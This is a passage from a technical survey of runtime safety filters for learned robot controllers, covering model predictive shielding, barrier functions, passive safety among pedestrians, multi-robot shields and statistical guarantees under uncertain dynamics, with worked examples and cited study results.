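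Gatekeeper searches over only one number, the switching time. A predictive safety filter has to choose a sequence of actions, and Agrawal and Panagou warn that solving nonlinear problems of this kind can take a long time or fail without warning. In their simulation of aircraft flying in formation around obstacles, gatekeeper found near-optimal trajectories in 1% of the time a general solver needed.

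### What each method needs

The table compares the methods for the robot at 1.30 m and 2 m/s. Both kinds of barrier function use $\kappa$ = 2 per second, and the switching times for gatekeeper are 0.1 s apart.

| Method | Robot's action | Model needed | Prepared in advance | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | brakes at 2 m/s² | simulator | backup policy, invariant set | one simulation |
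| Gatekeeper | brakes at 2 m/s² | simulator that also predicts the learned policy | backup policy, invariant set | one simulation per switching time |
| Projection onto a precomputed set | accelerates at about 0.9 m/s² | equations simple enough for the set computation | safe actions for every state | lookup and projection |
| Predictive safety filter | accelerates at about 0.9 m/s² | equations an optimiser can handle | terminal safe set and its controller | nonlinear optimisation |
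| Control barrier function | brakes at 1.4 m/s² | differentiable equations | margin function | small quadratic program |
| Backup control barrier function | brakes at 1.4 m/s² | differentiable equations | backup policy, invariant set | simulation with derivatives, larger quadratic program |

Gatekeeper is hard to use with a policy that steers from camera images, because predicting the policy's later actions requires predicting the images too. Model predictive shielding needs only the action the policy has already proposed.

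*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025) describes a method that needs even less preparation. It uses a simulator but has no description of which states are dangerous. It assumes that nothing can return from a dangerous state, such as a robot having tipped over. If a planner can find a way back to the state before a proposed action, the action must therefore be safe. If the planner finds none, the method draws another action from the learned policy rather than correcting or replacing the first, and it ends the run after too many failures. In a simulation with 15 obstacles and up to 3 million checks, it never accepted an unsafe action. It wrongly rejected about 264,000 safe ones when the planner had to return very close to the earlier state, and about 28,000 when the tolerance was twice as large.

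### Which choice works better

Kim and colleagues compared three of the methods in simulation, with a conventional controller in place of the learned policy. In one test, a robot had to travel along a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through it. The backup policy drove the robot into a side pocket. Gatekeeper left the main controller's action unchanged at 87.5% of steps, model predictive shielding at 55.3% and the backup control barrier function at 28.8%. The robot reached the goal with Gatekeeper, but with the other two methods it kept returning to the pocket and never arrived. In a motorway test, the percentages were 100%, 67.5% and 60.8%, in the same order, and the car completed the task with all three methods.

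Correcting actions led to more interventions than replacing them in both tests. But a tiny correction and full braking count the same, so the number of interventions doesn't show which method disturbed the robot more. The averages come from only five trials per test.

A study of a robot arm provides more direct evidence about what to do after rejecting an action. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, simulated an arm carrying objects past a charged battery. A metal object that comes close to both terminals at once can short-circuit it. The learned policy was OpenVLA, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The researchers kept the rule for rejecting actions fixed and compared four responses, each over 192 runs:

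- Holding cancels the commanded movement.
- Retreat moves the object away from the terminals.
- Barrier projection looks for a small correction that keeps enough of the current margin.
- Sampled search tries a list of alternatives, starting with those closest to the command.

The table gives the results for a rule that rejects actions expected to bring the object within 20 mm of both terminals. A run counts as hazardous if the object actually comes that close.

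| Response | Task success | Hazardous runs | Actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Holding | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Barrier projection | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Sampled search | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Holding reduced the number of successes by about two thirds and was no safer than retreat. It also led to ten times as many rejections, probably because the arm stayed in place and the policy kept proposing the same movement. Similarly, Bastani's simulated vehicle often stopped permanently in front of an obstacle.

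Barrier projection and sampled search resulted in far more hazardous runs than retreat did, without a statistically significant gain in task success. Cao and colleagues attribute this to small corrections keeping the object near the edge of the permitted region, where it can easily come too close. As evidence, they report that letting barrier projection use more of the margin at each step raised the hazard rate from 10.9% to 17.7% under another rejection rule. With a second policy carrying a bowl, both minimal corrections left the hazard rate at 9.4%, the same as without a filter, while retreat under the 20 mm rule cut it to 3.1%.

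These results do not apply directly to certified filters, because the study's projection was approximate, looked only three steps ahead and had no proof of safety. The test also favoured retreat, because the rule's limit and the threshold for counting a hazard were both 20 mm, so an object held at the limit had no room for error. Cao and colleagues show that rejection rules that perform very differently at one fixed margin perform almost equally when each has a suitable margin. They did not repeat this comparison for the four responses, so barrier projection with a wider margin might have done as well as retreat.

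## Pedestrians, vehicles and other robots that keep moving

The safety proof for model predictive shielding needs an invariant set. When all the obstacles are fixed, like walls and furniture, the states in which the robot is at rest form one. In a hospital corridor they do not, because a porter with a trolley can run into a stopped robot, and avoiding contact then depends on the porter as well as on the backup policy.

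### States from which a collision is inevitable

Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, call a state an inevitable collision state if every trajectory the robot could follow from it eventually leads to a collision. The definition accounts for the motion of both the robot and the obstacles. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of Steven LaValle's textbook on planning, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 metres away. The vehicle will hit the wall within 0.07 seconds, and no steering or braking can prevent it. For a slow robot, these states are almost the same as actual collisions, but their number grows dramatically with speed.

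A state can be unrecoverable without being an inevitable collision state. For example, the robot described earlier was too close to a pillar to brake but might still have swerved.

To apply either definition among moving obstacles, the robot has to know where they will be. Fraichard (2015), in *Motion Safety with People*, gives two conditions for provably avoiding every collision: the robot must make each decision in time, and it must have a complete model of how its surroundings will change, up to a suitable horizon. Such a model is nearly possible for automated carts on a fixed timetable, but not for people.

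### Everywhere a person could be

A cautious designer can plan for the worst case instead of forecasting one path for each person. A person's reachable set contains every position the person could occupy at a given time. If people walk no faster than $V$, this set after $t$ seconds is a disc of radius $Vt$ around the person's current position, cut off by any walls.

Suppose a robot moving at 2 m/s brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 1 second to stop. In that second, a person who can walk at 2 m/s could move up to 2 m in any direction. If the person starts in the middle of a corridor 4 m wide, they could reach either wall, so the robot can't count on either side being free.

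After ten seconds, the disc of places where a person might be has a radius of 20 m. Fraichard points out that the disc eventually covers the whole environment. Every state of the robot is then an inevitable collision state, because every trajectory leads to a place where a person might be. A planner that accepts only provably collision-free trajectories finds none, so Fraichard concludes that nobody can guarantee that a robot moving among people will never collide.

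Designers can estimate probabilities, which allows the robot to minimise its risk but gives no strict guarantee. Fraichard, whose motto is "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing", would rather prove a weaker property.

### At rest when contact happens

Passive safety, the weaker property, requires the robot to be at rest if a collision takes place. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012) developed it in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* for robots that can observe only part of an unknown environment. Such a robot has to avoid "braking inevitable collision states", from which it can't stop before contact however it brakes. It only needs to predict people's positions until it has stopped, so their reachable sets grow for just a second or so.

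A shield can provide passive safety if the designer redefines a safe state as one where the robot is either touching nothing or standing still. Every state at rest is then safe whatever other people do, and the brakes keep the robot at rest, which restores the invariant set. Before accepting an action, the shield simulates braking and checks that the robot would stop before anyone could reach it. One step later, each person is inside the disc the shield predicted for that moment. The discs it has already predicted for later moments cover everywhere that person can go next, so braking is still safe and Bastani's induction works as before.

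Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used a computer program for checking proofs to prove passive safety for a broad class of controllers modelled on the dynamic window approach. Their robot moves at speed $v$, accelerates at up to $A$, brakes at $b$ and makes a new decision at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds. It may accelerate only if its distance $d$ from every person satisfies

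$$d > \frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon v\right) + V\left(\varepsilon + \frac{v + A\varepsilon}{b}\right).$$

The first two terms are the distance the robot needs if it accelerates until its next decision and then brakes. The last term is the distance a person can walk in that time. For the robot in the wall example, moving at 2 m/s, the first two terms come to 1.31 m, the same limit as in the simulation. A person who can walk at 2 m/s adds 2.30 m, for a total of 3.61 m.

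The proof holds however people move, as long as they never go faster than $V$. If the designer sets $V$ to 2 m/s and a child runs at 4 m/s, the guarantee no longer applies.

Under passive safety, responsibility for a collision depends on who is moving. Mitsch and colleagues start from the idea that a robot is safe if it can never be to blame for a collision. It is to blame if it hits a stationary object or is still moving when it touches a person. If the robot is at rest, whoever ran into it is to blame. Fraichard adds that if everything that moves is passively safe, there are no collisions, since at least one party to a collision has to be moving.

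A robot still counts as passively safe if it pulls out in front of a forklift truck and stops there when the driver no longer has room to brake. Mitsch and colleagues also prove a stronger property called passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. If the driver needs up to $\tau$ seconds to react and the truck brakes at $b_o$ or harder, the required distance grows by $\tau V + V^2/2b_o$. For a truck moving at 2 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 2 m/s², this adds 2 m, so the robot has to keep 5.6 m away instead of 3.6 m.

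Passive orientation safety is a property defined for robots whose sensors don't cover every direction. The robot is responsible for collisions at its front and sides, while anyone who hits it from behind is responsible for that collision.

### The freezing robot problem

Passive safety allows a robot to drive near people, but only slowly. With the figures above, a robot 1 m from a person may accelerate only if its speed is below 0.54 m/s. At 50 cm the limit is 0.16 m/s. At a lift door or in a canteen queue, somebody is nearly always within 31 cm, and at that distance a stationary robot is not allowed to start moving, even away from them, because the formula ignores its heading.

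Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call this general difficulty the "freezing robot problem". Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stays where it is. Worst-case discs can cause this, but so can the predictions many planners use instead, which give each person a most likely path with an uncertainty that grows over time. In a dense crowd, these uncertain regions also merge until they leave no gap.

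Trautman and Krause argue that the planners predict people's movements as if the robot were not there, which is a more basic mistake than inaccuracy. Pedestrians get through crowds because others make room for them, and people also make room for robots.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) tested a cooperative planner in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to cross 6 m of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain, and the researchers recorded 488 runs over about three months. The planner predicts a range of possible paths for each person and for the robot, then gives less weight to combinations in which two people, or a person and the robot, come close together, since people usually avoid that. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most likely combination. An operator stopped the robot if it came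 within 1 m of a person and neither was doing anything to avoid a collision, and the researchers counted those runs as unsafe.

The cooperative planner was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs. A planner with similar predictions of each person's path but no model of cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs. It often planned paths close to the walls to avoid the crowd, and the robot could not steer precisely enough to follow them. A simpler version of the cooperative planner, which did not model people's likely destinations, was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs. This suggests that modelling cooperation matters more than predicting individual paths well. However, the operator walked within a few metres of the robot and may have influenced the crowd in every run.

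The researchers also tested a cautious planner based on the dynamic window approach. It drove straight towards the goal at whatever speed let it avoid a collision, and it had no unsafe runs. But above 0.55 people per square metre, it stopped and waited for the crowd to thin out. It could not steer around anyone, so a more agile planner might have coped with a somewhat denser crowd.

Relying on cooperation weakens the guarantee. A shield that assumes people will step aside can use smaller reachable sets and accept more actions, but its proof then covers only people who do step aside. Whether they do depends partly on whether they notice the robot. Trautman and colleagues found that the first version of the cafeteria robot, a low base with a camera and a laptop, was nearly invisible to people in a crowd. People responded well when the team gave it a body about the size of a human torso, a tablet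 for a face and a sun hat. A proof about braking distances can't account for the effect of a robot's appearance, so evidence for cooperation has to come from trials, which support only a claim about average risk.

Althoff, Althoff and colleagues (2010) also give up the strict guarantee in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, because they observe that a robot that avoids all inevitable collision states has to stop and wait too often in crowds. Their planner instead estimates the probability of a collision from each state, allowing for the possibility that people react to the robot, and accepts a certain level of risk.

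A designer could put a passively safe shield behind a cooperative planner to guarantee that the robot is at rest when contact happens. But the shield would reject most of the actions that make the planner useful in a crowd, because those actions bring the robot close to people the planner expects to move.

### A library of backup policies

Sometimes the problem is where the robot stops. If staff are rushing a stretcher down a narrow hospital corridor, a robot that stops in front of them is passively safe but blocks their way. It should go into a side room instead, and which room is available depends on where the robot is.

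Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, therefore let the robot choose among many manoeuvres. They call these fallback policies rather than backup policies, because a fallback policy does not have to end in an invariant set. The method is a relative of the backup control barrier function, and corrects the main controller's action instead of replacing it. At each step it does the following:

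1. It simulates every policy in the library from the robot's current state and records the smallest safety margin along each path, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle.
2. It discards every policy whose simulated path violates a safety requirement.
3. For each remaining policy, it works out which actions would keep that policy's margin from shrinking too quickly. It discards the policy if there are none.
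4. It selects the policy that permits the largest range of actions, and the robot carries out the permitted action closest to the one the main controller proposed.

If every policy is ruled out, the robot follows the one with the largest margin, which may not be enough to avoid a collision. The simulations are independent, so a computer can run them in parallel. In a test with a simulated drone, expanding the library from 6 to 66 policies increased the computing time per step only from 13.5 to 23.4 ms.

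The library can change as the robot drives. In the hospital test, the robot generates a room-entry policy for each nearby room whose doorway it can detect and reach. Under this policy, the robot follows a series of points through the doorway and waits inside. The other policies in the library are to stop, reverse, drive in one of 12 directions, or continue with the main controller.

Each of the 100 test cases has 50 people walking about the building and two or three stretchers moving along the robot's corridor at 3.0 m/s. The stretchers leave no room for the robot to pass, and its top speed of 2.85 m/s is too slow to outrun them. To succeed, the robot must reach its goal within three minutes without a collision. A run also fails if the filter finds no permitted action.

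Kim and colleagues compared seven filters. Four used a single backup policy, which retraced the robot's route in reverse: model predictive shielding, gatekeeper, the backup control barrier function and a single-policy version of the new method. The other three used the whole library of policies. The first was the multiple-backup method, which extends the backup control barrier function by calculating a correction for every policy and applying the smallest. The second was the full new method, which chooses the policy that permits the most actions. The third was a variant of the new method that chooses the smallest correction instead.

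| Filter | Success | Collision or no permitted action | Out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | 4% | 90% | 6% | 2.8 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 14% | 86% | 0% | 18.0 ms |
| Backup control barrier function | 0% | 98% | 2% | 25.2 ms |
| Single fallback policy | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4.0 ms |
| Multiple backups | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100.4 ms |
| Policy library, smallest correction | 1% | 96% | 3% | 8.3 ms |
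| Policy library, most permitted actions | 86% | 12% | 2% | 8.0 ms |

The first four filters did poorly largely because of the backup policy they had to use. Retreating along the corridor can't work against something faster than the robot, and none of these filters had the option of entering a room. In the earlier corridor test, gatekeeper reached the goal with a backup policy that drove into a side pocket. The table therefore doesn't show how well model predictive shielding would do with a suitable room-entry policy.

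The last three filters had the same library of policies, so the difference between 1% and 86% comes from how each filter chose among them. Kim and colleagues explain that the smallest correction usually lets the robot continue along its route. By the time the stretchers force a larger one, the robot no longer has the time or space to reach a room. Choosing the policy that permits the most actions makes the robot turn aside earlier.

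The simulations cover 7.2 seconds, and a manoeuvre that is safe for that long may still fail later. Suppose the robot accelerates from rest at its maximum of 1.7 m/s² to flee from a stretcher. If the stretcher starts more than about 3.5 m behind, it won't have caught up after 7.2 seconds, so the retreat counts as safe. But in a long corridor without exits, the stretcher eventually catches up. For general fallback policies, Kim and colleagues claim safety only over the simulated time. They prove lasting safety when every policy is a certified backup policy and neither the robot's dynamics nor the safety requirements change. That proof doesn't cover a stretcher that comes into view halfway through a run, because its arrival changes the safety requirements.

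Another theorem concerns whether the library is large enough. Suppose some manoeuvre, in the library or not, would keep the robot at least 50 cm clear of everything over the simulated time. If the library contains a policy whose path always stays less than 50 cm from that manoeuvre's path, that policy also avoids collisions. An escape with less clearance therefore requires a library whose policies are more closely spaced. In the simulated drone test, in a warehouse with 45 moving obstacles, the failure rate was 8% with four directions to choose from, 5% with 16 and zero with 64.

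### Swerving on an icy road

A car in traffic often has a better option than stopping. In a simulated road test by Kim and colleagues, a car drives at 10 m/s on a three-lane road and meets one or two obstacles on a patch of black ice. It detects how slippery the road is only when it enters the patch. If all four wheels braked at the limit of their grip, it could stop in about 5 m on the dry road and about 20 m on the ice. The simulated car brakes only with its rear wheels, so its actual stopping distances are longer. The library contains full braking, a lane change to the left, a lane change to the right and the main controller, which follows the current lane and ignores obstacles.

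The table gives the share of 100 runs that ended in a collision or with no permitted action. For filters with a single policy, the road results are ranges across braking and the two lane changes. The last two columns cover simulated drones in the warehouse and among 48 flying spheres. In both, the single policy always retraced the route.

| Filter | Icy road | Warehouse drone | Drone among spheres |
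|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | 73–80% | 77% | 100% |
| Gatekeeper | 76–82% | 68% | 100% |
| Backup control barrier function | 34–62% | 74% | 15% |
| Single fallback policy | 14–78% | 75% | 1% |
| Multiple backups | 0% | 85% | 84% |
| Policy library, smallest correction | 34% | 82% | 16% |
| Policy library, most permitted actions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the road, no single manoeuvre worked in every run because the obstacles' lanes varied. The multiple-backup method also avoided every failure there, but it averaged 494 ms per step, compared with 6 ms for the policy library. That is too slow for a car, which covers almost 5 m in that time at 10 m/s. A large library isn't always necessary. Among the flying spheres, the version with a single fallback policy failed in only one of 100 runs.

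The main controller in all these simulations was conventional. The method can also correct a learned policy's actions, but including the learned policy in the library would require predicting its future observations. In a hardware trial, a small rover with a library of 50 policies drove between waypoints among three walking people for three minutes. A motion-capture system supplied everyone's position, so the trial did not test whether the rover could detect people with its own sensors.

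### Shields for several learning robots

Other robots are easier to predict than people if they share their plans. But each robot's safety then depends on what the others do when their shields intervene. Suppose two robots drive along a corridor at 2 m/s, one behind the other. The leader can brake at 2 m/s² and stop in 1 m, while the follower brakes at only 1 m/s² and needs 2 m. If the gap is less than 1 m, the follower is safe only if the leader doesn't use its backup policy.

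Two robots' backup policies can conflict even when each is harmless by itself. If two delivery robots both yield to a stretcher by entering the same small room, they may collide in the doorway. A shield that simulates each robot separately would allow both manoeuvres.

Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, extend model predictive shielding to such groups. One option is to treat all the robots as a single large robot and apply the original method. This is safe, but whenever one robot needs its backup policy, every robot has to use its own, including those at the other end of the building. Their method, multi-agent model predictive shielding, lets as many robots as it can continue with their learned policies:

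1. It predicts the state of the whole group after every robot has carried out its learned policy's action.
2. From that state, it simulates all the backup policies together and notes which robots fail to reach a safe state of rest.
3. If every robot succeeds, the group carries out the actions.
4. Otherwise, it switches the robots that failed to their backup policies for this step, and repeats the prediction and the simulation. If all of those robots had already switched, it switches the entire group.

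The repetition is necessary because one robot's braking can endanger another. In the paper's example, three robots drive side by side and the middle one is about to hit an obstacle. If only the middle robot braked, the robot on the right would run into it, so the method makes both brake. The left robot keeps following its learned policy.

With $N$ robots, there are $2^N$ ways to divide them between learned and backup policies. The method tries at most $N+1$ of these, because each repetition switches at least one more robot to its backup policy. For ten robots, that is at most 11 of 1,024 divisions, so the method may switch more robots than necessary. The safety proof is the same as for a single robot, applied to the state of the whole group. If the current state is recoverable, the group stays safe when every robot uses its backup policy, so the method always has a safe option.

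This requires a lot of communication. Zhang and colleagues assume a central computer that has the exact position, speed and heading of every robot and the positions of all goals and obstacles. It also needs each robot's learned policy, backup policy and dynamics, and must send its decision to every robot before the next step. Each robot could instead run the whole calculation itself, but all the robots would then need identical information. If two of them had slightly different positions for a third, they might reach different decisions about which robots should brake.

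Zhang and colleagues tested groups of three and four simulated robots with three or four obstacles, over 500 runs for each combination. The backup policy was to brake as hard as possible. The simulation covered 120 steps, exactly the time a robot needs to stop from top speed. Although training had penalized collisions, the learned policies alone kept fewer than half of the robots safe throughout a run with four robots and four obstacles. Both the new method and the shield that switches the whole group together kept every robot safe in every run. The robots reached their goals far more often with the new method, often by a factor of about ten. Groups of three did so almost as often as without a shield, but groups of four did much worse, probably because the robots got in one another's way more and so braked more often.

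The theorem does not cover a robot that does not follow the scheme, for example because its radio has failed. Suppose two robots approach each other head-on at 1 m/s with 60 cm between them, and both can brake at 2 m/s². Each needs 25 cm to stop, so in the shared simulation they stop 10 cm apart. If only one brakes, they collide after 0.37 seconds, while the braking robot is still moving at 0.26 m/s, so even the robot that follows the scheme loses its passive safety.

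A designer can guard against this by treating any robot that stops responding as if it were a pedestrian, with a reachable set that depends only on its top speed. If that speed is 1 m/s, the other robot has to start braking when the gap is 75 cm, compared with 50 cm if both brake. It also has to keep this larger distance before the radio fails, because braking at 60 cm would be too late.

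## Uncertain dynamics and imperfect sensing

A shield's simulation is only as accurate as its model of the robot, as the earlier example of worn brakes showed. A wet floor can have a larger effect. If the robot brakes at only 1.5 m/s² instead of the modeled 2 m/s², it needs 1.47 m rather than 1.10 m to stop from 2.1 m/s. If it began accelerating when it was 1.31 m from the wall, it would hit the wall at about 1.05 m/s.

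If the designer knows that braking deceleration never falls below 1.5 m/s², the simplest remedy is to use that figure in the model. The robot then stops in time on any floor, but on a dry one it starts to brake about 37 cm earlier than necessary. Other manoeuvres have no single worst-case value. A robot that swerves between two pillars may hit one if its tyres grip less than expected, and the other if they grip more.

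Errors that vary at random are less harmful than errors that are always in the same direction. Suppose the speed the robot loses in each 0.1 s braking step varies randomly by up to 0.05 m/s in either direction. Some of the errors cancel, so after 11 steps the speed is typically off by about 0.1 m/s. On the wet floor, the robot loses 0.05 m/s less speed than expected at every step, so after 11 steps it is moving 0.55 m/s too fast.

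### Robust model predictive shielding

In 2019, Li and Bastani extended model predictive shielding to handle random errors. In their model, the next state is $f(x, u) + w$, where the disturbance $w$ has zero mean and a known distribution. This covers gusts of wind but not a floor that is always slipperier than modeled.

Their backup policy is a tracking controller. When it takes over, it plans a path to a nearby resting state as if there were no disturbances. At each later step, it observes where the robot is and recalculates its actions to steer it back towards that path. Near the resting state, a linear quadratic regulator holds the robot in place. Without these corrections, the disturbances would accumulate and the robot's possible positions would spread further apart at every step.

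To check an action, the shield does the following:

1. It predicts the state to which the learned policy's action would lead, and plans the backup policy's path from there.
2. It simulates the backup policy many times from that state, with new random disturbances each time.
3. For every time step $t$, it fits a box $B_t$ around the simulated deviations from the planned path. The box has a lower and an upper limit for each state variable.
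4. It shrinks the safe set by each box, and accepts the action if the planned path stays inside the shrunken sets and ends inside a similarly shrunken invariant set.

If $\bar x_t$ is the planned state at step $t$ and $N$ is the horizon, the conditions are

$$\bar x_t \in \mathcal{S} \ominus B_t \ \text{ for every } t \le N, \qquad \bar x_N \in \mathcal{I} \ominus B_N,$$

where $\mathcal{S} \ominus B$ contains the states that stay in $\mathcal{S}$ after any deviation in $B$. For example, if the simulated robots stray up to 3 cm to either side, the planned path has to keep an extra 3 cm away from every obstacle.

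Li and Bastani call a state robustly recoverable with failure probability $\varepsilon$ if the backup policy brings the robot safely from it into the invariant set with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The check can wrongly classify a state as robustly recoverable if the simulated disturbances happen to be milder than usual, which makes the boxes too small. The sampling error $\delta$ is the probability of this mistake.

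For a robot with $n$ state variables, their bound on the number of simulations $K$ for one box is

$$K \ge \frac{n \ln(2eK/n) + \ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With four state variables and $\varepsilon = \delta = 5\%$, this requires about 17,900 simulations. The true requirement is roughly twice that, because the proof uses $n$ degrees of freedom for a box that has $2n$ sides. Each box also covers only one time step, so the risks of all $N+1$ steps add up. To keep the total risk at 5% over a 20-step recovery, the formula requires about 13 million simulations.

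The main theorem guarantees that, at each decision, a shielded robot in a robustly recoverable state moves to another such state with probability at least $1 - 2(N+1)\delta$. Li and Bastani explain that the risk of an entire run cannot be bounded under their assumptions, because at every step there is some chance of a disturbance large enough to push the robot out of the safe set.

Running this many simulations is too slow for a moving robot, so Li and Bastani took two shortcuts that, as they acknowledge, break the guarantee. They computed the boxes once, from a single starting state, and reused them everywhere, so the boxes may be too small for states where disturbances have a larger effect. They also estimated the invariant set from long simulations instead of proving it, so the robot might be able to leave it in a way that no simulation showed. In a third change, the backup policy plans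 its path inside the shrunken safe set from the start, which helps more recoveries pass the check. This change doesn't break the guarantee, because the proof allows any backup policy.

The experiments used 1,500 simulations for the shrunken sets. With four state variables and $\delta$ = 5%, the paper's formula shows that this number supports only a failure probability of about 15% per time step.

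They tested the shield on the cart-pole and on a small simulated robot among randomly placed obstacles. One version of this robot could accelerate in any direction, and another had to steer like a car. The learned policy alone was often unsafe. The original shield, which simulates a single future without disturbances, was only slightly safer, while the robust shield kept the robot safe in every run. With the robust shield, performance fell most for the car-like robot, whose probability of reaching the goal dropped by about 20%. A variant with a linear tracking controller was just as safe but performed much worse on the cart-pole and the car-like robot because it could recover from fewer states.

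### Counting simulated recoveries

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, Li and Xu, 2021) uses simulations instead of the boxes. Its shield runs $K$ simulations of the learned policy's action followed by the backup policy, each with different disturbances. It accepts the action only if the robot reaches the invariant set safely in all $K$ simulations.

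If a recovery fails with probability $p$, all $K$ simulations succeed with probability $(1-p)^K$. To keep this below $\delta$ whenever $p$ is $\varepsilon$ or more, the shield needs

$$K \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\!\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}.$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 5\%$, this gives 59 simulations. (The paper prints both values as 0.95, which must be a mistake, since it also gets 59.) The formula does not include the number of state variables.

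At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is almost exactly 3, so $K$ simulated recoveries without a failure support a failure rate below about $3/K$. Supporting a rate below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 failure-free simulations, and below one in a million takes about three million.

The table compares the computing time per action on the cart-pole. Bastani and colleagues measured the times for the statistical shield and estimated those for the robust one.

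| $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ | Simulations (statistical shield) | Statistical shield | Robust shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 0.15 s | 11.9 s |
| 5% | 59 | 0.39 s | 56.9 s |
| 1% | 459 | 3.03 s | 1,958 s |

At the speed in the last row, three million simulations would take about five and a half hours for each action. The simulations are independent, so a computer can run them in parallel, but making ten decisions a second would require running them about 200,000 times faster.

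The test is also conservative, because one failed simulation is enough to reject an action. An action with a true failure rate of 1%, well within a limit of 5%, passes all 59 simulations only 55% of the time, so the shield rejects it 45% of the time. But if the learned policy keeps proposing a slightly unsafe action, the shield will eventually accept it. For an action with a failure rate of exactly 5%, the chance of at least one acceptance reaches about 50% after 14 checks. An action with a failure rate of 20% passes only about twice in a million checks.

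The disturbances within one simulated recovery may depend on each other, as long as the recoveries are independent. The method therefore suits the wet floor. The designer can draw a level of grip for each recovery and keep it constant throughout, but has to know how often each level occurs.

### Failure per recovery and failure per mission

A failure limit of one in a thousand applies to a single recovery, so the risk over a whole mission can be higher. If a delivery robot uses its backup policy 50 times on a mission, and each use fails independently with that probability, 4.9% of missions include at least one failure.

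Even this calculation may be too optimistic. The check averages over all the disturbances that might follow an accepted action, but the backup policy is most likely to take over after a bad disturbance, so actual recoveries may fail at a rate higher than $\varepsilon$. Multiplying $\varepsilon$ by the number of learned actions the shield accepts gives a safer bound on the risk of a mission. A robot that makes ten decisions a second for ten minutes may take 6,000 such actions. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the risk per mission is at most 0.6%, but if $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The sampling errors $\delta$ add up in the same way.

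Bastani and colleagues do prove a guarantee for runs of unlimited length. They make the limit stricter at every step, with

$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{6\varepsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2},$$

so that the limits for all steps together sum to $\varepsilon$, and they treat $\delta$ the same way. If both totals are 5%, the first decision takes 114 simulations, but the thousandth takes about 570 million. They expect practical systems to keep $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ constant instead, which leaves only a guarantee for each step.

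The long-run guarantee also needs an invariant set, which the robot cannot leave despite the disturbances. In the earlier leaning-robot example, each lean $x$ led to a next lean of $0.5x + x^3$, and the robot stayed upright from any lean up to about 0.71. If an outside push can add up to 0.05 to the lean at every step, the region of leans up to $r$ is invariant only if $0.5r + r^3 + 0.05 \le r$. The largest such $r$ is about 0.65. If a push can add more than about 0.14, no region is invariant, because the correction is too weak for small leans and the cubic term is too strong for large ones. Bastani and colleagues use the same reasoning for robots with many state variables. They assume that the disturbances have a known maximum and that the dynamics are smooth enough to limit the error of a linear approximation.

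The experiments repeated Bastani's cart-pole and vehicle tests with added noise, and all 100 shielded runs in each setting were safe. If each accepted action had carried a 5% risk, almost none of the long runs would have ended safely, so the actual risks must have been far below the limit. However, by the $3/K$ rule, 100 safe runs only show that fewer than about 3% of runs fail. The added noise was also Gaussian, and therefore unbounded, so these tests fall outside the theorem's assumptions.

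### Learning the dynamics

Both methods need a model from which the shield can draw random futures. If no model is available, the robot can learn one from experience, but the shield must then account for how limited that experience is. Suppose the robot has braked on a certain kind of tile 20 times without sliding. The best single estimate of its chance of sliding is zero, but chances as high as 14% are still consistent with the data at 95% confidence. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which shields based on such single estimates violated their safety requirements. The paper's shield accounts for uncertainty in the learned probabilities and becomes less restrictive as the robot collects more data.

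The shield that Goodall published in February 2026 learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives each prediction a standard deviation, which is small near recorded data and large far from them. The shield uses one Gaussian process for each state variable to predict how that variable will change in the next step.

The shield uses the measured state and the known sensor noise to calculate the mean and covariance of the robot's possible states after each step of the backup policy. The exact distribution soon becomes too complicated, so after every step the shield replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. It then draws an ellipsoid extending 3.82 standard deviations from each mean, and accepts the learned action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in the invariant set.

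This calculation needs no random samples, so a stricter limit on the failure probability takes no extra time to check. Goodall allowed a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per decision. Parts of the paper give 1 in 100,000, but most of its figures are consistent only with 1 in 10,000. To check the same limit at 99% confidence, the statistical shield would need about 46,000 simulations per decision. Goodall's check took 1.7 seconds for a 20-step recovery of the cart-pole, compared with 36 seconds for 5,000 samples from the same learned model. Even 1.7 seconds is much too long for a robot that makes ten decisions a second.

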